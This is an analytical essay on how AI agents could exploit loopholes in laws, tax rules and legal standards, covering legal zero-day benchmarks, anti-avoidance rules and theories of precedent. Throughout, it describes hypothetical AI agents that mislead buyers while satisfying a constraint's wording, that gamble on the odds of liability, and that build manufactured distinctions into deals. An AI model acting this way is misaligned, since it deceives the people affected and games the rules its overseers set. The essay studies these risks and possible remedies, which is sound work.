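In *AIs Hacking the Law* (November 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a group that says it used language models to find a substantial number of previously unrecorded vulnerabilities in German law. Schneier considers the work to be at an early stage but expects more of it. The group published only examples that it thought would do no serious harm. The quoted passage gives no count, and no court has ruled on the examples, so they indicate only what may be possible.

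### Testing a law before it takes effect

Legislators can use the same tools by having AI agents look for loopholes in a draft bill and fix them before it takes effect. Liu and colleagues recommend this use of their method, with human experts verifying what the models find. Software companies already do something similar when they check programs for certain errors before release. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, recalls that Microsoft began using a model checker, a tool based on mathematical logic, to catch faults in the device drivers that used to crash Windows.

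One way to search for loopholes is to translate the law into a formal language first. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles use a planning program to search the translated tax rules for profitable sequences of actions. The program can search far more thoroughly than a person reading prose. But translating the law takes a lot of work, and a translator who chooses one reading of an ambiguous word hides any loophole that depends on the other.

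AI models did poorly in the best direct test of reviewing laws before enactment. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, asked lawyers to plant a serious flaw in existing legislation, usually by making a small, plausible change to a definition or another important clause. They then asked six AI models to review the altered text as if for Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the country's federal laws. The best model found the planted flaw in 10 per cent of its attempts, but the test used so few altered texts that the margin of error included zero.

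In *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, Diakopoulos (2026) summarises the published version, which had nine puzzles. Four were never solved by any model, and success rates on the other five ranged from 3 to 30 per cent. The models had no search or other tools, and Diakopoulos expects they would do much better with them.

Most of the difference between Sadler and Sherburn's 10 per cent and SocioHack's 61 per cent may come from the counting, rather than from AI being much better at attacking laws than at reviewing them. Sadler and Sherburn report the success rate of a single attempt, while Liu and colleagues count a fix as found if any plan in a run matches it. If attempts on the five solvable puzzles were independent, 60 attempts would find the flaw at least 84 per cent of the time, even for the puzzle with the lowest success rate, 3 per cent. Including the four puzzles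 that nobody solved, the overall rate would be about 50 per cent. That is much closer to SocioHack's rate, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

Repeated attempts also produce many wrong answers. At a success rate of 3 per cent, a reviewer would read about 33 suggestions for every correct one. Models may not help much with the sorting, since the tax study found only weak to moderate agreement between their grades and an expert's. Private agents also have to sort good ideas from bad, but they can often try a tactic and see whether anyone objects. A legislature can't test a draft this way until it has become law.

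### Can the legislature stay ahead?

A legislature has some advantages. It can keep a draft private, test it for months, and choose when the law takes effect. It can probably afford more computing power than almost any single principal. Suppose a draft contains 50 gaps, and each search has a 0.001 chance of finding any particular one. A thousand independent searches would leave about 18 gaps undiscovered, and ten thousand would leave practically none.

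Shared blind spots can also help the legislature. If it tests the draft with the model that most agents use, it finds nearly every gap those agents could find. In the earlier example, where the model could find one gap in ten, a thousand searches would uncover practically all of those gaps. Agents running on that model would not find the others, however often they searched.

The rules wouldn't be safe from the next model, because developers release stronger models every few months and a code may stay in force for decades. A government could try to preserve its lead by reserving the strongest models for its own drafters for a time. This restriction would have to bind developers too, since they have each model first. It would also be hard to reconcile with an order in which everyone has a highly capable agent, and it would leave citizens with weaker legal help than the state they might need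 to challenge.

The legislature could also give agents less room to be inventive. It could forbid a seller's agent to answer questions about defects except on a standard form, or require agents to report new tactics. The United Kingdom has had a similar reporting rule for people since 2004. Promoters of certain tax avoidance schemes must disclose them to the tax authority, so that it can learn of a scheme before many people have used it. Restrictions on conduct would probably reduce the number of loopholes, but they would also make agents less useful to their principals.

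The first argument against the legislature is that it has to publish its rules, while agents can search them for loopholes in private. It may learn of a loophole only after a non-principal has lost money and worked out why. Testing before enactment can also miss very rare gaps. If each search has a 0.00001 chance of finding a given gap, instead of 0.001, ten thousand searches of the draft would leave about 45 of the 50 gaps. Agents running a million searches after enactment would then find nearly all of those.

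The problem is worse for existing laws. Legislatures wrote them when a determined search for gaps required expensive lawyers, and no one has searched most of them that thoroughly. Testing new bills doesn't fix loopholes in existing ones, and amending all those laws would be an enormous task.

Written rules are slow to amend even when a government is paying close attention. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips that exceeded certain thresholds, including one for how fast chips exchange data. By November Nvidia was offering the A800, a modified chip that stayed under that threshold. The government took until October 2023 to revise the rules and close this loophole, even though an executive agency could change them without a vote in Congress.

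Fixing loopholes quickly may matter more than testing rules thoroughly. Suppose, in an invented example, that agents use a loophole in 1,000 sales a day and the buyer loses 200 each time. If the legislature takes a year to pass a patch, buyers lose 73 million. Better testing that prevented half of all such loopholes would halve the expected loss. Patching this one within a week would cut the loss by 98 per cent, to 1.4 million. This assumes that the patch works, which SocioHack gives reason to doubt, since agents there received a patch after every round and kept finding ways to satisfy its wording.

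On this evidence, testing drafts is worth doing because it should remove the gaps that current models find easily. Testing is much less likely to protect a detailed code for long if the code's wording alone decides what agents may do. The German group whose work Schneier quotes also thinks lawmakers will need advanced AI to make legislation harder to exploit. But it says courts currently handle most exploits by interpreting the law, a defence that none of these experiments included.

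## Do broad standards resist loophole-seeking agents better?

The seller's agent in the flat sale misled the buyer without breaking its constraint, which banned only falsehoods, because everything it said was true. Under a constraint worded as "an agent must not mislead a non-principal", the truth of its statements would not have excused it. Lawyers have long argued that a broad standard like this is harder to evade than a precise rule, and tax authorities now rely on that argument against expensive advisers.

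### The argument for leaving a norm open

Lord Hardwicke was Lord Chancellor of England from 1737 to 1756. He presided over the Court of Chancery, which administered equity, a body of law that offered relief where the common-law courts could not. In a June 1759 letter to the Scottish judge Lord Kames, he argued that such a court should not define fraud, because once it announced how far it would go, people would escape it through "new schemes, which the fertility of man's invention would contrive". The American judge Joseph Story quotes the letter in *Commentaries on Equity Jurisprudence* (1839).

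Story also recounts that the Roman jurist Servius defined fraud as pretending one thing and doing another to deceive someone. Labeo objected that a person can cheat without pretending anything, and proposed defining fraud as "any cunning, deception or artifice" used to cheat or deceive another. He dealt with the gap by broadening the definition, whereas a legislature writing patches would have added the missing cases to it.

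Equity's idea of fraud would cover most of what happened in the flat sale. According to Story, a person can misrepresent a fact by acts as well as by words, so a court could consider the August viewings and the fresh paint, which the legislature's clause on half-truths did not cover. He adds that even an innocent misrepresentation is a ground for relief, so an adjudicator who followed him might not have to decide whether an AI agent can intend to deceive.

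The tax scholar David Weisbach made an economic version of the argument in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Under precise rules, if drafters make a mistake about a rare transaction, taxpayers rearrange their affairs to take advantage of it, and the transaction becomes common. Drafters therefore have to get even the rare cases right, and the tax code keeps growing. If a court can override the rules when someone abuses them, drafters don't need to address most rare cases.

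In a later article, *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines* (2002), Weisbach analyses the benefit using the elasticity of taxable income, which is how much reported income shrinks when the tax rate rises. Doctrines that block avoidance schemes reduce this elasticity and so make the tax system more efficient. But courts can't identify avoidance perfectly, and taxpayers distort their behaviour in response.

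### How tax law uses open standards

Many lawyers once held that taxpayers could use any lawful scheme, however contrived, to reduce their tax. *GAARs and the Nexus between Statutory Interpretation and Legislative Drafting* (Avi-Yonah and Pichhadze, 2017) cites well-known statements of this view in the British *Duke of Westminster* case and the US case *Gregory v. Helvering*.

Evelyn Gregory lost her case in 1935 even though each step she took fitted the wording of the tax statute. Her company owned shares that she wanted to sell, and she would have paid more tax if the company had handed them to her as a dividend. So she set up a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it within days and took the shares, claiming that this was a tax-free corporate reorganisation. According to Klehr Harrison's *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023), the Supreme Court decided that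 what she did, apart from the tax motive, was not what the statute was meant to cover.

US courts developed the economic substance doctrine from such cases, and Congress codified it in 2010 as section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the doctrine is relevant, courts disregard a transaction unless it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. Congress left courts to decide when the doctrine is relevant, as they would have without the section, so judges continue to develop the standard.

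The United Kingdom started with legislation, enacting a general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) in 2013 after a study group led by the barrister Graham Aaronson recommended one aimed narrowly at abusive schemes, according to guidance from HMRC (2018), the UK tax authority. A GAAR is a standard, even though it is called a rule. Under Part 5 of the Finance Act 2013, *General anti-abuse rule*, an arrangement made mainly or partly to gain a tax advantage is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". An adjudicator must consider, among other things, whether the results fit the policy of the tax provisions and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit shortcomings in them.

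A tax scheme survives if someone could reasonably consider it reasonable, even if HMRC doesn't. Ross Martin's *More GAAR advisory panel opinions in HMRC's favour* calls this a "double-reasonable test".

HMRC also needs an opinion from an independent advisory panel before it can finally cancel the advantage or impose a penalty, as Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions* (2017) explains. A court must take the panel's opinion into account but doesn't have to follow it.

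### Did avoidance fall?

The best evidence comes from *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024), which compared the change in companies' tax avoidance after their country enacted or strengthened a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) with the change among companies not affected by a reform. Avoidance fell by an economically significant amount, both under conventional GAARs and under rules resembling the economic substance doctrine. The effect was strongest among companies that had avoided the most tax beforehand and in countries where the taxpayer has the burden of proof. This is an association, since a government that passes a GAAR may also start auditing companies harder around the same time, and the two effects are difficult to separate.

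*Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming*, a 2026 working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, cites an estimate that companies shift about $850 billion in profits to tax havens each year, and notes that profit shifting persists even though many countries have adopted GAARs. This is compatible with Cowx and Kerr's result, since avoidance can fall and still be large.

Enforcement matters too. *Anti-tax avoidance rules and tax complexity* (2025) found that people regard GAARs as less complex in developing countries, presumably because officials there often enforce them poorly.

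The British record is harder to interpret. The Treasury minister Mel Stride told Parliament in a written answer of May 2018, *General Anti-abuse Rule Advisory Panel*, that the panel had published 12 opinions and had sided with HMRC in every case referred to it. This might mean that the standard works well, or only that HMRC referred the most blatant schemes. By June 2022 the panel had published 19 opinions, and Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) reported that at least 80 per cent of them concerned contrived employment schemes. These figures do not show how many schemes the rule deterred.

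All this evidence is about people and companies with human advisers, who are often unsure what a court will do. Some of the deterrent effect may depend on that uncertainty, and capable AI agents might be much less uncertain.

### An agent that predicts the adjudicator

Suppose a misleading answer is worth 100 to a seller, and the sanction is 1,000 if an adjudicator holds the seller liable. If p is the probability of liability, the expected gain is

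100 − 1,000p

which is positive whenever p is below 10 per cent. An agent that cares only about the money will give every such answer with a probability below 10 per cent and withhold the rest. The constraint is still worded as "must not mislead", but the agent in effect follows a rule against taking more than a one-in-ten chance of liability. Only agents that predict adjudicators well know where that line falls.

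An agent's choices depend partly on how well it can predict liability. Suppose an agent could give a hundred answers, each worth 100, and would lose 1,000 for each one it was held liable for. The chance of liability is 2 per cent for half of them and 58 per cent for the other half. An agent that can't tell them apart estimates 30 per cent for each, so it expects to lose 300 to gain 100 and gives none of them. An agent that can tell them apart gives the fifty safer ones and expects to gain 80 on each.

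That is an improvement if the safer answers are harmless, because an honest seller no longer has to hold them back. Prediction undermines the standard when a harmful answer is unlikely to lead to liability, perhaps because adjudicators tend to excuse it or because buyers rarely discover the deception. If only one misled buyer in twelve complains, the chance of liability is at most about 8 per cent, so deceiving buyers is profitable even when the adjudicator decides every case correctly.

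Tax lawyers call the corresponding gamble the audit lottery. In *The Failure of Disclosure as an Approach to Shelters*, Weisbach discusses Peter Canellos's argument that the tax shelter industry depends more on this lottery than on the substance of tax law. Canellos therefore thought that disclosure combined with penalties could stop, or at least slow, the boom in shelters, but Weisbach disagreed.

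An agent of this kind closely resembles the "bad man" whom Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, described in *The Path of the Law* (1897). The bad man does not care about right and wrong but wants to know what the courts will do to him. Holmes suggested looking at law from this man's point of view to distinguish it from morality, and defined law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". The AI henchman that O'Keefe and colleagues warn about has the same outlook but can predict court decisions much better.

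Such predictions may already be good enough in a few areas. The models that Aidid and Alarie cite reportedly predict economic substance rulings with more than 90 per cent accuracy. If the errors are spread evenly, fewer than one in ten of the transactions those models clear would fail in court, a failure rate just low enough to make the gamble in this example worthwhile.

### Restoring the deterrent

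The simplest remedy is a larger sanction. With a gain of 100 and a sanction of 10,000, the act is worthwhile only when the chance of liability is below 1 per cent.

Actual penalties are far below that level. Ross Martin gives the maximum GAAR penalty as 60 per cent of the tax at stake, on top of any ordinary penalties. Ignoring ordinary penalties, interest and fees, a taxpayer who saves 100 in tax and then loses the case must repay the 100 and pay another 60. If the chance of losing is p, the expected gain is 100 − 160p, so the scheme is profitable if that chance is below 62.5 per cent. Lowering this threshold to 10 per cent would require a penalty of 900 per cent of the tax. The US penalty for transactions without economic substance is smaller, at 20 per cent of the underpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer didn't disclose the transaction adequately.

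A legislature could instead require agents to refrain when in doubt. For example, it could forbid an act if there is more than a 2 per cent chance that an adjudicator who knew all the facts would hold it unlawful. An agent that obeys this duty gains nothing from an act being hard to discover. The adjudicator could also check the agent's estimate, since an agent that put the chance at 8 per cent and went ahead has broken the duty even if the act turns out to be lawful. But an agent could make optimistic estimates or none at all, so the adjudicator would need to produce its own.

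Tax law has milder versions of this duty. In older guidance, HMRC tells taxpayers to remove any abusive advantage from their own returns without waiting for a notice or a panel opinion. Putting the burden of proof on the taxpayer has a similar effect, since doubts then count against the person who chose to act. Cowx and Kerr found that GAARs work best when the taxpayer bears this burden, which is some evidence for placing it there.

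Developers could also build agents that care about the purpose of the constraint. Such an agent would consider whether the buyer will be left believing something false, however likely a complaint is. This is the only one of these remedies that works when nobody would find out. But the agent still has to recognise when it is defeating a purpose, which the trained model in Liu and colleagues' experiment often failed to do.

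### How rulings rebuild the edges

Even if agents can't predict adjudicators at first, every published ruling makes the next one easier to predict. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003) that people who apply rules tend to soften them with exceptions, while people who apply standards tend to firm them up with tests and sub-rules, so the two become more alike over time. The change from a "prompt" decision to a 48-hour limit is an example of a standard being firmed up.

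Hardwicke himself contributed to this process in *Chesterfield v. Janssen* (1751), where he listed five kinds of fraud. They included bargains so bad that no sane person would offer them and no honest one accept them, and "catching bargains" with heirs who sold their expected inheritances cheaply. By 1839 Story could also describe misstatements that equity would not remedy, such as trifling errors, opinions, and claims about facts equally open to both sides. The seller's agent in the flat sale would no doubt rely on the last exception, because the buyer could have commissioned a damp survey.

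The British panel's opinions set similar boundaries. The first was about a scheme for rewarding employees with gold bullion, and two of the next three were about much the same scheme. A later one, according to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinions*, covers when certain arrangements for repaying a loan from a company may not be abusive. HMRC publishes the opinions to help people recognise abusive schemes, but an adviser can also use them to design a scheme that falls just outside what the panel has called abusive.

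Even a ruling on a side issue can help a promoter. In August 2026, Tax Policy Associates' *Property118's tribunal win* reported that a UK tribunal had unexpectedly sided with Property118, a firm that had sold landlords a tax avoidance scheme. The tribunal decided only whether the firm should have disclosed the scheme to HMRC, not whether the scheme worked, but the firm was already using the win as a "hook" to start selling it again. The GAAR was not at issue.

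Three rulings would be enough to recreate the loophole in the flat sale. Suppose the constraint is now "an agent must not mislead a non-principal", and these disputes arise in turn.

| What the seller's agent did | Ruling | What later agents learn |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about damp, it described the treatment and guarantee but left out last winter's damp | It misled the buyer. An agent that describes a repair must also disclose any later recurrence in its records | Don't mention the repair |
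| Asked about damp, it replied only that buyers should commission a survey. The buyer didn't | It did not mislead the buyer, because the advice was a warning that there might be damp | Advising a survey is a safe answer |
| It advised a survey and offered viewings only in August, when the wall looked sound | It did not mislead the buyer. Sellers may choose viewing times, and a survey would have found the damp | August viewings are safe if the agent also advises a survey |

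Each ruling is reasonable on its facts, but together they let a seller's agent who has photographs of the damp advise a survey, show the flat in August and say nothing more. Once agents give the same advice about every flat, it stops being a warning and many buyers ignore it, so the next buyer ends up with a damp wall, as the first did.

This resembles the patching in SocioHack, where agents kept finding ways to satisfy the wording of each new patch. But here the original standard still applies, so a fourth adjudicator can hold that stock advice is misleading when the agent has photographs of the damp, and can give that buyer a remedy. A seller who relied on the second ruling would have a fair complaint. An adjudicator who wants to spare honest sellers such surprises will stick to the earlier rulings, which gives loophole-seeking agents the fixed boundary they need. A standard therefore keeps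 its resistance only if adjudicators are willing to upset some expectations.

### What honest people pay

A broad standard can also harm honest sellers, who may not know what it requires until an adjudicator has ruled against them. Poland enacted a general anti-avoidance rule in 2003, and its Constitutional Tribunal struck it down in May 2004, largely because taxpayers could not tell clearly enough what it covered.

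Uncertainty also makes honest people too cautious. Suppose a helpful and truthful answer about damp is worth 20 to the seller, but an adjudicator has a 3 per cent chance of wrongly finding it misleading. With a sanction of 1,000, the expected loss is 30, so her agent says nothing. If the sanction rises to 10,000 to deter the bad man, even a 0.3 per cent chance of error is enough to keep her agent silent. Buyers lose as well, because agents will answer fewer of their questions.

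Better prediction helps honest agents, since an agent that can tell its answer is safe doesn't need to hold back. But if some principals have agents that predict much better than others, the same standard gives those principals more room to act, whether or not they are honest.

A broad standard also leaves a lot to the adjudicator's discretion. O'Reilly, in *Economics and Economic Substance*, argues that the economic substance doctrine has no basis in economics. Courts often ask whether a transaction would have made a profit before tax, but O'Reilly points out that failing this test doesn't show that a transaction wastes resources. Some supporters reply that the doctrine is only a rough test for harmful transactions and works well enough in practice. A rough test can catch schemes that the legislature overlooked, along with transactions it would have allowed.

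The British double-reasonable test limits this discretion by giving taxpayers the benefit of the doubt, but it also allows schemes on which reasonable people disagree. A capable agent would look for those schemes and could probably produce a respectable argument for most of them.

### Can AI models apply a standard?

An agent can't follow the purpose of a standard, or predict rulings under it, unless it can apply the standard to new facts. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) was an early test of this ability. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or an investment adviser, must act in the interests of the person they serve. From more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, Nay selected the 1,000 that discussed such duties most extensively. A language model then broke each opinion into steps, each with a situation, an action and the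 court's view of the action. After discarding unsuitable results, Nay had just over 500 opinions, with a median of seven steps.

In other prompts, a model was given only the situation and the action and had to predict whether the court's view was positive or negative. A model that always gave the same answer would have been right about half the time.

| OpenAI model | Accuracy | Accuracy when the model reported higher confidence |
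|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | Not available |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 78% | 81% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The test also had weaknesses, which Nay partly acknowledges by calling the results provisional. The best-performing model had also written the labels, and a team of paralegals had not finished checking them. Some descriptions gave the answer away. In one, a bank "failed to review trustees' performance at reasonable intervals". A model that understood little about fiduciary duty could still guess that a court would disapprove.

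Even taken at face value, 81 per cent accuracy would not be enough for the agent to pick out acts with less than a 10 per cent chance of liability. If the errors were spread evenly, an act the model confidently approved would still have a 19 per cent chance of liability. With a sanction of 1,000, the agent would expect to lose 190 to gain 100.

Models have improved greatly since then, but the newer evidence on standards is indirect and mixed. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested 2025 models on broken tax strategies, and the models applied the standard "arguable" too generously. Liu and colleagues' model had trouble recognising its own loopholes, which suggests a similar weakness, though that model was small. Neither result shows what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

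People apply even precise rules inconsistently. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce the same speed limits, and their programs issued significantly different numbers of tickets from the same driving data. A fair test of AI models would therefore compare them with human adjudicators on the same disputes. It would describe the facts neutrally and include conduct that no court has considered.

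It would also need to test duties owed to people other than the principal. An agent owes a fiduciary duty to its principal, so a model that had mastered that duty would serve the seller of the flat more faithfully but might not recognise when it was misleading the buyer.

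## How does a decided case bind the next one, and can AI agents follow cases?

Sellers' agents needed only three reasonable rulings to learn how to hide damp again. A later adjudicator could still decide for the buyer, but only if the earlier rulings allow it. That depends on which part of a ruling binds, and on how different a new case must be before an adjudicator may decide it the other way.

### The part of a ruling that binds

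The binding part of a decision is its holding, the point of law the adjudicator had to settle to decide the dispute. Suppose the adjudicator in the flat sale holds the seller liable because the agent's answer hid a defect, and adds that a disclaimer in the contract would have made no difference. The contract had none, so the remark is not part of the holding. Lawyers call such a remark a dictum, and later adjudicators may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

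Adjudicators therefore have limited power to settle questions before a dispute raises them. US federal courts may not give advisory opinions, which answer a legal question outside a real dispute. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) explains this ban as a way to avoid groundless rulemaking.

Adjudicators who lack the authority to overrule the flat ruling can avoid it only by distinguishing it, which leaves it in force for cases without the difference they relied on. If any difference were enough, even a different address, no precedent would bind. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike and different in infinitely many ways. A theory of precedent therefore has to identify which differences count.

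### Two accounts of how precedent binds

Formal accounts usually reduce a case to its factors, meaning facts that favour one side or the other. In a simplified version of the flat sale, which the buyer won, the damp was hidden and the buyer asked about it. Both factors favour the buyer. The buyer also had an agent who could have ordered a survey, a factor that favours the seller.

The simpler account relies on a fortiori reasoning, from the Latin for "with greater reason". A new case must go the same way as the precedent if it is at least as strong for the side that won. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) gives the exact condition. Let W be the set of factors for the winner in the precedent, and L the set for the loser. Let W′ and L′ be the same two sides' factors in the new case. The precedent binds if

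W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L

A precedent binds when the side that won before still has every factor it had and the other side has nothing new. If the next buyer asks about hidden damp and has no agent, the buyer's case is stronger than the precedent, so the buyer must win. But if the next buyer has an agent and nobody asks about damp, the buyer's side has lost a factor, and the precedent leaves the case open.

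The reason account also considers why the winner won. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond proposed it in *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005), and the philosopher John Horty gave it a formal version in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011). The adjudicator states a reason R, made up of some or all of the winner's factors. The decision ranks R above everything on the losing side, and later adjudicators have to respect that ranking. The precedent binds if

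R ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L

If the stated reason in the flat sale was "hidden defect", the buyer who didn't ask must win. An adjudicator who decided for the seller would have to rank "the buyer had an agent" above "hidden defect", which is the reverse of the ranking in the flat ruling. If the stated reason was "a hidden defect that the buyer asked about", the adjudicator can again decide for either side. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the a fortiori account as a special case of the reason account, in which the stated reason includes every factor for the winner.

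| New sale, compared with the flat sale | A fortiori account | Reason account, if the stated reason was "hidden defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Same factors | Buyer must win | Buyer must win |
| Buyer had no agent | Buyer must win | Buyer must win |
| Buyer didn't ask about damp | Open | Buyer must win |
| Damp was in plain view | Open | Open |
| Buyer asked, but the contract had a disclaimer | Open | Open |

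In an open case the buyer may still win, but the precedent doesn't require it.

An adjudicator who chooses the reason for a ruling has something like a legislature's power. If the reason is "hidden defect", a ruling about a buyer who asked also decides the cases of buyers who didn't ask, although nobody argued those cases. A narrower reason does less damage if it is mistaken, but it protects fewer people.

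Sometimes adjudicators can't agree on a reason. Sunstein argues that people with very different values can often still agree on who should win a particular dispute, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Caputo sees this as a strength of case law in a society that disagrees about principles. On the reason account, however, it weakens the precedent. If a panel of judges agrees that the buyer should win but not why, its ruling has only a fortiori force, and the buyer who didn't ask has to argue the case from the beginning.

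### Manufactured distinctions

The disclaimer in the last row of the table shows a weakness in both accounts. A precedent binds only if the losing side has nothing new, so a seller's agent can escape every earlier ruling by adding one new consideration in the seller's favour, such as a disclaimer, a two-day cooling-off period, or a discount of 50 "for any defects not yet discovered". Lawyers have long looked for distinctions once a dispute has begun, but an agent that has read every ruling can build one into each deal beforehand with almost no effort.

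Suppose agents have ten such additions, and adjudicators would reject every combination of them. If the first seller to reach an adjudicator used all ten and lost, that ruling would cover every later seller who used some of them, because no later seller would have added anything new. But agents could begin with single additions, then try pairs, then sets of three. No earlier ruling would cover the next combination, so settling the matter could take 1,023 disputes, one for each combination.

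The additions can work even if adjudicators usually reject them. Suppose hidden damp costs a buyer 400, and bringing a claim costs 250 that the buyer can't recover. If precedent guarantees a win, the buyer gains 150 by claiming. If a disclaimer lowers the chance of winning to 60 per cent, the buyer expects to recover only 240, which is less than the cost of the claim, and doesn't bring it. No adjudicator then rules on the disclaimer, so it continues to deter other buyers.

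An agent may not need to manufacture anything if the precedents already conflict. Suppose a second adjudicator overlooks the flat ruling and decides for a seller who hid damp from a buyer who asked about it and had no agent. That buyer had a stronger case than the buyer in the flat sale. If the facts of the flat sale arise again, the flat ruling requires a decision for the buyer, but the mistaken ruling requires one for the seller. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example with the same structure. Legal systems need a further principle to choose between these rulings, such as preferring the higher court or the later decision. *When Precedents Clash* therefore includes courts and time in its formal model as well as facts.

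### What limits them

Both accounts start from a list of factors that somebody has already drawn up, but an adjudicator can refuse to put the disclaimer on that list. A warning that this wall had been damp would be a reason to favour the seller, because the buyer would have learned something from it, whereas a buyer learns nothing about the wall from a paragraph that agents attach to every contract. The adjudicator could require the seller to prove that the disclaimer changed what the buyer knew or could do.

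That is a standard, with the strengths and weaknesses of other standards. Agents would respond with additions that are only slightly genuine. The discount of 50 is real money, even if the damp costs far more to repair, so somebody has to decide how large a discount must be to count.

A broader stated reason can also help settle later cases, but only if the adjudicator describes the losing side broadly as well. The broad reason "hidden defect" alone leaves the disclaimer case open, because the disclaimer adds to the seller's side. Suppose instead that the flat ruling treats the buyer's agent as one example of "a general opportunity to investigate" and holds that a hidden defect outweighs any such opportunity. A disclaimer that urges buyers to investigate then adds nothing new to the seller's side. A later adjudicator might still object that the first one had no disclaimer to consider and went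 further than the dispute required.

A legal system could also restrict distinguishing. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* describes a strict model in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies to the new case. The disclaimer would then make no difference, but good distinctions would be ignored too, so a buyer who knowingly accepted the risk of undiscovered damp in return for a third off the price would also win. The strict model also turns "hidden defect" into something close to a written rule. Agents would stop adding disclaimers and start looking for ways to make a defect count as disclosed, perhaps by putting the photographs thousands of pages into the sale documents.

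Adjudicators have several ways to resist manufactured distinctions, but nearly all of them require judging which facts matter. An AI agent that follows precedent in good faith must make the same judgment before it acts. Researchers have studied parts of this ability in language models, mostly in settings far simpler than a sale.

### Why written principles leave room for disagreement

Developers mostly guide language models with written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and those judgments become the training signal. How the model interprets the principles therefore affects what it learns.

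*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models disagree about such principles. The researchers rephrased 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution as rules and asked five open-weight models whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent.

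They then tried two remedies from legal practice. The first was to give every model the same strategy for interpreting a rule. They wrote 12 strategies, including a narrow one that sticks to the text and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose, and tested them on the five most disputed rules. The models usually disagreed less when they shared a strategy, but the strategies that worked varied from rule to rule.

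The second remedy was to rewrite the rules, and He and colleagues tried it on the five rules on which the 12 strategies disagreed most. A language model proposed new wording, and a judge model applied each version once with each strategy. The disagreement score ran from 0, when all 12 judgments matched, to 1, when they split evenly.

| Subject of the rule | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
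|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

A rule that can be applied consistently may still fail to protect people. The original rule on torture required a response to "discourage and oppose" it, while the new one only forbids promoting or condoning it. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning, but a response that says nothing about torture seems to satisfy the new wording more easily than the old. The ban on falsehoods in the flat sale was also easy to apply consistently, but it didn't protect the buyer. He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a rewritten rule matches its author's intent.

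They list precedent among the devices that keep human courts consistent, but they didn't test it.

### Adding cases to principles

A collection of decided cases could make a vague principle more specific. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to build one, using requests for legal advice as their example. They began with 33 questions that people might ask a chatbot, many from Reddit. One came from the owner of a mobile game company that sold its users' data. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed what would affect whether a kind of answer was appropriate. For the game company, the experts wanted to know whether any users were children and what the terms of service said.

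The language model GPT-4 then wrote variations of each question that changed one of these details at a time. In the last step, members of the public rate possible answers to each variation and correct details that make no sense.

Changing one detail at a time is also a good way to test a precedent. For the flat sale, a model could write versions in which the buyer didn't ask, the contract had a disclaimer or the seller offered a discount. If people decided these versions in advance, agents would have fewer open cases to exploit. But an agent could still invent a distinction that nobody had thought of. Feng and colleagues describe a process for collecting cases but don't test whether it improves a model's behaviour.

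Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that principles and cases need each other. A model told to be "just" has to rely on whatever its training data suggest the word means. Examples of just decisions make the instruction more definite, but the model can't apply them to new cases without some idea of which similarities matter. In the repositories, experts choose those similarities, and Caputo thinks this makes the method less open to a range of views than it could be.

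He therefore proposes supplementing each principle with human decisions from varied cultures and circumstances, including decisions in cases where two principles conflict. The earlier paper suggests a way to collect them. When someone supports a principle such as fairness, a language model would generate examples of what that principle might require, and the person would mark the ones that match what they meant. People who chose different principles might still agree on many of the same cases.

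This could also expose a weak constraint before agents use it. Most people who supported "an agent must not state a material falsehood" would probably change their minds about the wording after seeing the flat sale. But Caputo offers legal theory and a proposal, and says the testing is still to be done. He also worries that models would generate mostly typical examples, while agents looking for loopholes would concentrate on unusual ones.

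### A direct comparison of rules and cases

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared rules with cases directly on two tasks that depend on a group's unwritten norms. One was to predict whether moderators of three Reddit communities would keep or remove a comment. The other was to predict how toxic two groups of people would find a social media post, on a scale from 1 to 5. Both groups had seen toxic content, but only one had been its target.

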